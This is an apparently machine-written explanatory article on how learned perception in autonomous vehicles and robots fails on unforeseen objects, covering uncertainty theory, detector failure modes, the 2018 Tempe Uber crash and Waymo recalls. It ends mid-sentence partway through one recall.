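# Unknown unknowns in learned perception for autonomous vehicles and robots

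## What an unknown unknown is for a perception system

An unknown unknown is something that the designers of a system did not know they had to consider. The phrase was already used in American defence procurement in the late 1960s, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made it famous at a press briefing in 2002. For an autonomous vehicle or a mobile robot, it means something in the way that nobody who built the machine allowed for. Engineers also call this ontological uncertainty, after ontology, the study of what exists.

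An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, turns sensor readings into motion in steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. A detector finds the parts of the recording that seem to contain an object, and a classifier labels each one, for example as "car" or "pedestrian". Many networks do both in one pass. A tracker links detections over time to estimate each object's speed and heading. A predictor estimates where each object will be in a few seconds, often with one motion model for people and another for vehicles. The planner then chooses a path and a speed. Mobile robots use much the same steps. An error in one step can affect all the later ones. If the detector misses a ladder lying in the lane, the tracker has nothing to track and the planner chooses a path as if the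 ladder weren't there.

Most detectors learn through supervised training. People draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images and label each box from a list, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes this as a search for a function *h*: *X* → *Y* with low expected loss, where *X* is the space of possible inputs and *Y* the space of possible outputs. For a classifier, *Y* is the label list, which engineers fix before training and which more training data does not extend. Suppose the list contains car, truck, pedestrian and cyclist. No label is correct for a horse-drawn carriage, so the network can only return one of the four wrong labels or no detection. Some developers add a catch-all label such as "other", but the network also learns that label from examples that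 somebody thought to collect.

A high confidence score does not reliably rule out such errors. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two test photographs that a modern image classifier wrongly labelled "typewriter keyboard", with 83 per cent certainty, and "stone wall", with 88 per cent.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) explains how an unknown unknown differs from ordinary doubt, using an imagined universe that contains only two planets. The paper models this universe in two ways.

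A deterministic model of two planets uses Newton's laws to calculate the pull of each planet on the other and, from their starting positions and velocities, every later position. A probabilistic model uses repeated observations of where the planets are to estimate the probability of finding a planet in any given region. Both are good models of the same universe. The deterministic model is useful for steering a satellite, and the probabilistic model for estimating the chance of an impact.

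Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains within a given probabilistic model. An observer using the probabilistic model of the planets cannot determine where a planet is at this instant, even if the probabilities are exactly right. The deterministic model of the same planets has no such randomness, so aleatory uncertainty depends on the choice of model at least as much as on the world.

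Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about something the model already includes. For example, a formula that treats planets as point masses gets their orbits slightly wrong because real planets are lumpy. A better formula would sum the gravitational pull over the actual distribution of mass, but that distribution has not been measured. The probabilistic model also has epistemic uncertainty, because a finite number of observations gives only approximate probabilities, which become more accurate with each new observation.

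Then the planets start to move in a way that neither model predicts, because there is a third planet. This is ontological uncertainty, which means not knowing that something relevant exists. In the deterministic model, the first planet accelerates toward the second at *Gm*₂/*r*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *m*₂ is the second planet's mass and *r* is the distance between them. The true equation has another term for the third planet, and adjusting *m*₂ can't compensate for the missing term for long. The probabilistic model's counts also describe a universe with two planets, and more of the old observations would only have made the observer more confident in those counts. Both models have to be rebuilt to include the third planet.

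As a rule of thumb, Gansch and Adee say that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness. They consider surprise a fair subjective sign of ontological uncertainty, but admit that the boundary between the two kinds is blurred. For example, a planet's small, unnoticed moon could count as an unmeasured lump in the planet's mass or as a body missing from the model. Similarly, a pedestrian inside a large carnival costume could count as an unusual pedestrian or as a type missing from a list of road users. The formal measure Gansch and Adee suggest, conditional entropy (roughly, the information about the real system that the model leaves out), does not settle such cases, because they also use it to describe epistemic uncertainty.

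### Why not two kinds?

Many engineers and most machine-learning researchers use only two categories of uncertainty, aleatory and epistemic. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) sets out the engineering version, in which an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same distinction with someone who speaks no Swahili. That person may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as about the toss of a coin, but a dictionary would settle the question about the word.

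On this view, the uncertainty due to the third planet is epistemic, because adding the planet to the model removes it. The definition is hard to fault, but its wording is awkward because it depends on what the modeller foresees. A modeller who has never thought of a third planet has no uncertainty about it to classify as epistemic or aleatoric. The planet's effects are likely to appear as unexplained scatter in the data, which looks like noise.

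The better argument for a third category is that it requires different work in practice, which is why Gansch and Adee keep the category. They illustrate this with a camera whose developers expect only cars and pedestrians, and they also assign probabilities to the example.

| Kind | Two planets | Camera for cars and pedestrians | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatory | Where a planet is at one instant, given exact probabilities | Whether the next object is a car or a pedestrian, given exact frequencies | Nothing, while the model stays as it is |
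| Epistemic | Uneven mass; probabilities from few observations | How often the classifier takes a pedestrian for a car | More observation and a finer model |
| Ontological | A third planet | An object that is neither | A fresh study of the domain, then an extended model |

A team that classifies the unlisted object as "epistemic" uncertainty will tend to collect more of the same data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this can fail completely. In Young's construction, all training data come from one place, where the labels are coin flips. At a second place, the label equals a fixed hidden bit. One sample from the second place reveals the label there, but any number of samples from the first leaves the prediction at fifty-fifty.

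The result still holds when the two places overlap a little. Suppose the label at the second place matches the hidden bit nine times in ten, and one routine sample in a million comes from there. By Young's bounds, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains after 780,000 routine samples. Ten samples taken deliberately at the second place bring it below 2 per cent of its original value (the bound is 0.6¹⁰, about 0.006, against a starting value of 0.368 in natural-logarithm units). For a test fleet, where the miles are driven can therefore matter far more than how many there are. A true unknown unknown is harder than Young's case because nobody knows where to sample, whereas Young's problem specifies the second place.

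In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, Fauriat (2026) points out that whatever lies outside a statistical model's specification does not widen its error bars, because they do not account for it. Fauriat states that a language model generated the essay's prose. The essay concludes that no formal method can treat ontological uncertainty from inside the model, and recommends adversarial review and deliberately widening the scenarios instead. This conclusion seems right for any single calculation, but it leaves open how much an outside check can find.

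Researchers do not agree on how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed its options to two directly opposed hypotheses. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the surviving hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number that survive. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another. For example, ten thousand cars running the same network all have the same gap in it, so their failures on an unlisted object are far from independent.

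### Unknown to whom?

Gansch and Adee consider what is unknown to the developing organisation, which includes its people and the requirements, diagrams and analyses where they record what they know. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue for asking separately what is unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle as a whole and to each learned model inside it. A network has no beliefs, so "unknown to the model" means that training has left the network unable to produce the right output for an object.

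A network trained only to find traffic signs has no output for a pedestrian, even though its engineers know about pedestrians. The vehicle may still brake in time, because a second network detects people. Such a gap does little harm as long as somebody knows about it and has covered it with another component.

At the level of the vehicle, Madala and Do describe a car whose developers left out snow because it rarely snows in the region. When it does snow, no part of the car is prepared for it. They also describe a car whose lidar detects a pedestrian that the camera network misses. The fusion software, which combines the sensors' outputs, ranks the camera higher and drops the lidar's detection. The car had the information but didn't use it, which Madala and Do call an unknown known. The fix is to change the design of the fusion software, since the lidar did detect the pedestrian.

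Their example of something unknown to the engineers is a pedestrian in a reflective costume. If nobody on the team has ever come across one, no requirement mentions it, no test includes it and the simulator has no model of it. The network may still cope, because learned models generalise to some extent, as Madala and Do acknowledge. But a reviewer can give little credit for a success that nobody predicted or tested. The engineers' ignorance is the most serious of the three, both for this reason and because only the engineers can repair the other two.

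### Hazards with nothing broken

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. But a perception system can be dangerous even when every part works as specified. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers that case. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are of two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the engineers specified, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either kind may be known or unknown at a given time.

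An insufficiency has no effect until it is activated by a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in a driving scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction. In an example from ISO (2022), an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the system's tendency to misclassify, and the triggering condition is whatever about the sign and its surroundings triggered the error. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that these definitions are circular, since "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency" are both defined in terms of "hazardous behaviour", which is itself defined in terms of them. In practice, engineers list potential triggering conditions first and confirm them when the hazardous behaviour appears.

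The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developers specified that the system should operate, such as types of road, weather, speeds and times of day. Limiting where and when the system runs can exclude whole classes of hazards, but it does not determine what the system will encounter within those limits. For example, a loose horse on a dry city street at noon may be well inside the ODD of a car whose developers never thought of horses.

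The standard sorts scenarios into four areas: known and not hazardous (area 1), known and hazardous (area 2), unknown and hazardous (area 3), and unknown and not hazardous (area 4). *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk in area 2 explicitly and change the function where that risk is too high. For area 3, they must show by statistical testing that the residual risk, the risk left after all safety measures, is low enough.

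The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk. In an example with invented figures, engineers know of a hundred hazardous scenarios that each occur once in 100 million kilometres, but have missed one that occurs once in 100,000 kilometres. The missed scenario occurs ten times as often as all the known ones combined.

Area 3 is also wider than ontological uncertainty because it includes untested combinations of known conditions. Engineers may have listed low sun, a wet road and a cyclist without anyone having tested the three together. A program that randomly varies the listed parameters can produce that combination, but it will never produce an object that has no parameter on the list.

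### What an assurance case is

Before release somebody has to argue that the system is safe enough. An assurance case is a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions stated, that a claim about a system holds; when the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, discuss a requirement that a detector locate hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. Cut down to three lines, a case for it might run:

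- Claim: within its ODD, the detector locates hazardous objects to within 20 cm, with no more failures than the agreed rate.
- Argument: the test recordings represent the ODD, so the failure rate measured on them is a fair estimate of the rate on the road.
- Evidence: the test results, and a review showing that the recordings cover every listed road type, weather condition and object type.

An unknown unknown undermines the middle line even when all the evidence is true. If horse-drawn carriages are missing from the list of object types, the recordings may well contain none, the review will still find every listed type present, and the measured failure rate may be excellent. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in operation the "assurance gap". They hold that when the gap comes from complete ignorance of something relevant, nobody can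 close it from within the system's own perspective, because that takes an outside view with other knowledge of the system and its surroundings.

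## How a learned detector gets an unfamiliar obstacle wrong

Suppose an automated car comes up behind a horse-drawn carriage on a city street, and the label list of its detector contains only car, pedestrian and cyclist. The perception software can get the carriage wrong in at least five ways:

- The classifier forces the carriage into a known class and reports a car.
- The detector absorbs it into the background and reports nothing.
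- The software reports an obstacle but gives it a wrong property, such as being harmless to hit.
- The software recognises the carriage but predicts its motion wrongly.
- The label keeps changing from frame to frame, and the tracker loses the carriage's history.

A detector can make several of these errors in one encounter. It may fail to report the carriage at 80 metres, label it a "car" at 50 and alternate between "car" and "pedestrian" at 30.

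Some errors originate before training, in the class definitions. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, define a pedestrian, for example, as anyone on the road except riders and the occupants of vehicles. This leaves unclear how to label the driver of a carriage. One labeller may draw a "car" box around the whole carriage, another a "pedestrian" box around the driver, and a third no box at all. Czarnecki and Salay suggest measuring how often labellers disagree, which would alert developers to the carriage only if one appears in the recordings.

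### Forced into a known class

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score *s* for each label. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which engineers read as probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Suppose the carriage gets scores of 4 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The output is therefore about 94 per cent car, 5 per cent pedestrian and 2 per cent cyclist, although the object is none of them. If the scores double to 8, 2 and 0, the output for car rises to 99.7 per cent.

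Scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 94 per cent car, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores, and subtracting 10 from every score leaves those unchanged. The percentage measures how well "car" fits compared with the other labels on the list, so it can be high even when "car" fits poorly.

Engineers can calibrate a classifier so that about 94 per cent of the labels it gives with 94 per cent confidence are right. But *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, by Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, points out that calibration is relative to a particular training set and fails for inputs too unlike it. None of the available labels is right for the carriage, so the classifier's answer will be wrong whatever its confidence.

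A detector often labels an unfamiliar object as a similar-looking one it has learned. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022) shows Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, labelling a zebra "horse" with high confidence. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020), Dhamija, Günther and colleagues show the same detector labelling an elephant "cow" with a score of 0.96. In both cases the detector had learned the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs. Those classes include horses and cows but not zebras or elephants.

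Labeling an unfamiliar obstacle as something it resembles may do little harm at first. If the detector labels the carriage a car, the planner will still try to avoid it. Harm is more likely later, when the software predicts that the carriage will move like a car.

### Confidence far from the training data

Something like the doubling of scores in the example happens in real networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence approaches 100 per cent as an input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction.

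A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of these units, with weighted sums between them, divides its input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score of class *k* is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, *s*ₖ = *v*ₖ·*x* + *a*ₖ.

Multiplying an input *x* by a growing number α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line can't return to one it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the scores of the top class *k* and any other class *j* is α(*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ)·*x* + (*a*ₖ − *a*ⱼ), which grows linearly with α, so the softmax confidence in *k* approaches 100 per cent. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region, and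 Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

Adjusting the output afterwards does not help. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides every score by a constant before the softmax. Dividing by 2 would return the doubled scores to 4, 1 and 0, but a larger α would cancel the correction. Rejecting low-confidence outputs does not help either, because the confidence is high.

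The problem comes from the architecture, and an older design, the radial basis function network, avoids it. Its scores are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, all scores approach zero, so softmax gives each of *K* classes a probability of about 1/*K*.

The theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because pixel values have a maximum, so α cannot grow without limit. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by α until the network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. Across four networks, at least 98.7 per cent of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95 per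 cent.

Unlike random noise, an image of a carriage on a street resembles the training images in most respects. A more relevant result from the same paper is that the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95 per cent on its own test images and 76 per cent on photographs from CIFAR-100, which covers other kinds of object. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to have low confidence on noise and on the highest-confidence variants of it they could find nearby. Confidence on noise fell from 83 per cent to 10, which is chance level for ten classes, but confidence on CIFAR-100 stayed at 76. So training that reduces overconfidence on inputs far from the training data may not reduce it for an unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary picture.

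*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a suitable form rules out arbitrarily high confidence, and that in ReLU networks this class outscores the others far from the training data. This helps a vehicle only if its planner treats the extra class as a possible obstacle. Many detectors already have an extra class, called background, and report no object when it scores highest.

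### Absorbed into the background

A detector like Faster R-CNN proposes many image regions that might contain an object, then classifies each one. In training, a region that overlaps a labelled box well enough takes that box's label, and the other regions serve as examples of background. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) describes the background class as including non-target objects as well as surfaces and scenery, all of which the detector learns to ignore.

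If carriages do appear in the training images but nobody drew boxes around them, training treats each one as background and lowers the scores for car, pedestrian and cyclist on anything that looks like a carriage. More images from the same streets, labeled with the same list of classes, would add more such examples and make the detector miss carriages more often.

A background score adds one term to the same calculation. If the carriage gets scores of 4, 1 and 0, as in the first example, and a background score of 6, the output for car falls from 94 per cent to 12 per cent, and background gets 87 per cent. With a reporting threshold of 50 per cent, the planner receives no detection of the carriage.

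Computer-vision researchers use the word "unknown" differently. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) distinguishes "known unknown" classes, which served as negative examples in training, from "unknown unknown" classes, which were absent from training. An unlabelled carriage in the training images is a known unknown in this sense, although it is an unknown unknown to engineers who never noticed it.

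Other detectors, such as RetinaNet and the YOLO family, score each class separately. They put each raw score through the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), and the results need not add up to 1. With the earlier scores of −6, −9 and −10, the car score becomes 0.25 per cent and the other two are lower still, so the detector reports nothing. Softmax without a background class would give car 94 per cent from the same scores. Training has also pushed each class's score down on everything outside that class. One would therefore expect such a detector to miss an unfamiliar object more often than it mislabels one.

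When a detector scores each class separately, each class has a boundary between "yes" and "no". The "yes" side extends without limit, so an object unlike anything in training can still fall on that side. Dhamija and colleagues warn that separate scoring often labels unknown objects confidently for this reason. Their illustration includes RetinaNet detecting a "cow" with a score of 0.77 in a scene without one. YOLO detectors of that period also computed an "objectness" score, meant to show whether a region contains any object of a known class. Dhamija and colleagues report that this score is also high for many unknown objects.

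### How often detectors miss and mislabel

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in *FindMeIfYouCan*. They used detectors for two sets of known classes: the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, and the road users and traffic objects of BDD100k, a driving dataset. From two large public collections, they then assembled 7,767 photographs that contain no object of the known classes. They checked the images by hand because an earlier version of the test had contained some of these objects, including people or parts of people in 106 images.

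The photographs form three groups. The "near" group contains objects similar to the PASCAL VOC classes, such as zebras (similar to horses), foxes (dogs) and laptops (televisions), and the "far" group contains less similar objects. The "farther" group is used for the detectors trained on BDD100k, whose driving images resemble the test photographs least.

Each detector also had an added rule for flagging detections as unknown. The simplest rule flags a detection when its highest class probability is below a threshold that 95 per cent of known objects exceed. The table gives the results with this rule for photographs from COCO, one of the two collections. The last column is 100 minus the other two.

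| Detector | Group | Flagged as unknown (%) | Given a known label (%) | No matching box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Near | 10 | 34 | 56 |
| YOLOv8 | Near | 11 | 32 | 57 |
| RT-DETR | Near | 21 | 3 | 76 |
| Faster R-CNN | Farther | 2 | 3 | 95 |
| YOLOv8 | Farther | 1 | 5 | 94 |
| RT-DETR | Farther | 12 | 15 | 73 |

In every row, the detector most often draws no box on the object. Mislabelling is common mainly for look-alikes. Averaged over detectors, the flagging methods correctly identified about 14 per cent of near objects and 3 to 9 per cent of farther ones, depending on the type of method.

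The table only weakly supports the argument about separate scoring. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR both score each class separately, while Faster R-CNN uses softmax with a background class. RT-DETR fits the argument on near objects, with many misses and few wrong labels, but YOLOv8's results are almost the same as Faster R-CNN's in both groups. The training data and the reporting threshold may well matter more than the form of the last layer. Montoya and colleagues note that a lower threshold would give the flagging methods more detections to work with.

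AUROC, the usual summary figure for such methods, can also mislead a reviewer because it covers only the boxes that the detector drew, so an object without a box doesn't lower it. It measures how well a score separates detections on familiar images from detections on unfamiliar ones, where 100 per cent is perfect and 50 is chance. One method reached 96.6 per cent with Faster R-CNN on the farther COCO photographs, yet it correctly identified only 4.2 per cent of the unknown objects. In the earlier version of the test, Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100k drew no box in 59 per cent of the images from one collection.

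These percentages do not measure miss rates on the road, because most of the photographs are not street scenes, and a driving detector may do better on a camel in a street than in a desert. Better data are scarce. *2COOOL* (2025), the outline of a workshop on hazards outside the label list, cites a survey that found that even driving datasets with dozens of object categories lack the rare examples needed to measure miss rates on the road.

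### Detected but misjudged

Safe driving requires more than detecting the carriage. *VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner cannot determine from the label "unknown" whether a region is safe to enter, damaging to hit or occupied by a person or animal. The paper trains a network to label each pixel with two properties, drivability and vulnerability, instead of an object name. Drivability has seven ranks, from "no valid motion target" up to normal driving in the current lane. Vulnerability has five, in rising order: nothing to collide with, light obstacles, heavy structures, protected road users such as cars, and unprotected people and animals.

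The training images all came from CARLA, a driving simulator. Zhang and colleagues then tested the network on real photographs of unusual objects on roads, such as animals and lost cargo, alongside four conventional networks they had trained on the same property labels. All five networks marked at least 97.8 per cent of the unusual objects' pixels as not drivable. Averaged over the ranks, the new network gave the correct vulnerability rank to 69.4 per cent of the pixels, compared with 57.1 per cent for the best conventional network.

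The new network's results varied widely around the average. It scored 92 per cent for the rank that contains protected road users, 78 per cent for people and animals, and 38 per cent for light obstacles. Mask2Former, a conventional network that did well on familiar scenes, scored 20 per cent for people and animals. A planner using Mask2Former's output would avoid driving over a cow but would often misjudge the consequences of hitting it. That matters when the car must choose between bad options, such as braking hard in front of a lorry or hitting whatever is ahead. The figures are based on pixels, so an animal close to the camera affects them more than a distant one.

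The predictor can still be wrong when the label and the properties are right, because it may have no motion model for carriages. If the software treats anything off its list as stationary, a carriage crossing the road at 3 metres per second will be 9 metres from its predicted position after three seconds. If the software treats the carriage as a slow car, it will predict smooth turns and steady lane-keeping, and will not predict that a frightened horse could pull the carriage 2 metres sideways in a second. Adding "carriage" to the detector's label list does not fix this, because the predictor also needs examples of how carriages move.

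When a detector gives two classes nearly equal scores, a small change in angle or lighting can change an object's label. Some trackers then start a new track, which has no history from which to estimate speed. An Uber test car's software discarded an object's history in this way before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

A longer unbroken history makes the speed estimate much more accurate. Suppose the sensors deliver ten frames a second, each measured position may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, and the carriage is crossing at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second. If the label changes every three frames and each change starts a new track, the first and last positions in a track are 0.2 seconds apart. The speed calculated from them can be wrong by 0.4/0.2 = 2 metres per second, which is more than the true speed. With two seconds of unbroken history, the largest error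 is 0.4/2 = 0.2 metres per second. Real trackers use better filtering methods than this calculation, but they also need a history of measurements.

### Detectors that take a text prompt

An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever a written prompt describes, instead of using a fixed list of labels. It is trained on very large collections of images with text. Open-vocabulary detectors find many more unfamiliar obstacles than conventional ones, but they also introduce new sources of error.

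In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested four open-vocabulary detectors and Faster R-CNN on 179 real street images. Each image had one labelled obstacle on the road, such as a toy or lost cargo. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO, one of the four, found 154 obstacles (86 per cent), while Faster R-CNN, which takes no prompt, found 37 (21 per cent).

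Grounding DINO also returned 1,888 other boxes, more than ten per image. Some of these must have been real objects, since only the one labelled obstacle counted as correct. Mütze and colleagues had also set the reporting threshold very low, at 0.1. But a car can't brake for ten extra boxes in every image, so another component would have to select the ones that matter.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how many obstacles the detectors found. When Mütze and colleagues changed the prompt from "object on the street" to "obstacle on the street", YOLO-World's count fell from 133 to 9 and Grounding DINO's from 162 to 118. An engineer has to choose the prompt before release, and its wording can exclude objects much as a label list does, but nobody can tell from the wording which ones. The four open-vocabulary detectors date from 2021 to 2024, so newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

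*From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (2024) reports that open-vocabulary detectors tend to misclassify unknown objects that resemble known classes and to miss those that don't. Montoya and colleagues found the same pattern in conventional detectors.

Prompting is even less reliable for judging what an obstacle means for driving. Zhang and colleagues described their drivability and vulnerability ranks in writing to six vision-language models, without further training. On the real road photographs, the best of the six marked 69 per cent of the unusual objects' pixels as not drivable, and three marked fewer than 20 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' own network, which reads the internal image representation of the vision-language model Qwen3.5, reached 98.6 per cent. The conventional networks trained on the same labels did about as well on this measure, so the high score is due to the training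 labels. The vision-language model seems to have helped with vulnerability, where Zhang and colleagues' network was 12 percentage points ahead.

Some developers give these models a smaller role. In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) look for gaps in the area that a conventional network identifies as road, and use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to filter out false alarms. They still say that conventional networks often misclassify or overlook unusual objects on the road.

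Mütze and colleagues also found errors that depend on where an object appears and have little to do with what it is. They used an image generator to make 2,000 versions of each selected street scene, each with an object painted at a random place on the road. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in particular parts of the image. The clusters remained when the painted object was always a robot, and their locations varied with the scene, prompt and detector. Some misses may have occurred because painted objects can look unrealistic, but that would hardly explain why the misses cluster by position. A detector can therefore pass a test that puts each new obstacle in only one place, yet miss the same obstacle a few metres away.

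## What recorded incidents show

Public records describe incidents in which an automated vehicle or robot mishandled what was in front of it. The most detailed record concerns a death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated using data from the car. For most later incidents, the main record is a recall filing. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means a software update to cars it already owns.

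### How to diagnose an incident

"The car met an unusual object" is of little use to an engineer who has to decide what to change. Four questions give a more useful answer:

1. Had the designers allowed for the phenomenon? Label lists, requirements, test plans and earlier incident reports can settle this if they predate the event. Interviews are weaker evidence, because by then everybody knows about the phenomenon.
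2. Did the system detect it in time? This means comparing the moment of first detection with the time the vehicle needed to stop or steer clear.
3. Did the system judge it correctly? The label, the properties (such as whether the object is harmless to hit) and the predicted path all need checking, at every moment up to the impact.
4. Did the planner respond sensibly to the information it had?

Whether the designers had allowed for something is a separate question from how the car performed. When an incident involves several faults, it helps to work out, for each one, whether the collision would still have happened without it.

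### Tempe: detected early and misjudged throughout

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own experimental ADS, and a human operator sat at the wheel to supervise. It had been travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second). The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

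| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
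| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop, 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds and about 26 metres to reach full braking, then another 16 metres to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision. If the software had predicted her path correctly even then, the car could have stopped with about 6 metres to spare, ignoring processing delays.

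The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It predicted paths partly from a "goal" that came with the label, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. As the woman walked steadily towards the car's lane, the software alternately predicted that she would stand still and that she would ride along the adjacent lane.

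The NTSB found that the system "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber's engineers must have known that people cross roads away from crossings, so the gap was in the specification rather than in their knowledge. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash.

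The planner then made things worse by suppressing braking for one second after the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The design also ruled out hard braking that would only reduce the force of a collision, so after the delay the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. About 22 metres remained when the emergency began. Had braking begun 0.2 seconds into the emergency, the impact speed would have been about 14 mph.

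The NTSB's formal "probable cause" is the operator's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone, rather than any of these faults. Uber's inadequate risk assessment is among the contributing factors. This is a reasonable finding about the accident as a whole, but an engineer who read nothing else would improve operator supervision and leave the software unchanged.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the software after the crash so that it kept an object's history when its label changed and no longer suppressed braking. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, the software classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The new version contained many changes, so the test does not show which one mattered most.

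Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. With ideal sensors, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Wrong path, wrong property

Two recalls by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, describe objects that the software seems to have detected and then misjudged.

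On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle along the shared center turn lane, with the pickup sticking out into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed vehicle would move.

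Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that the wrong prediction was due to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup. Perhaps the software predicted that the pickup would drive off in the direction it was facing, or that it would swing into line behind the truck as a trailer would. Neither document gives the predicted path, so this is a guess.

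The other recall followed a collision on 21 May 2024, when a Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four conditions had to coincide:

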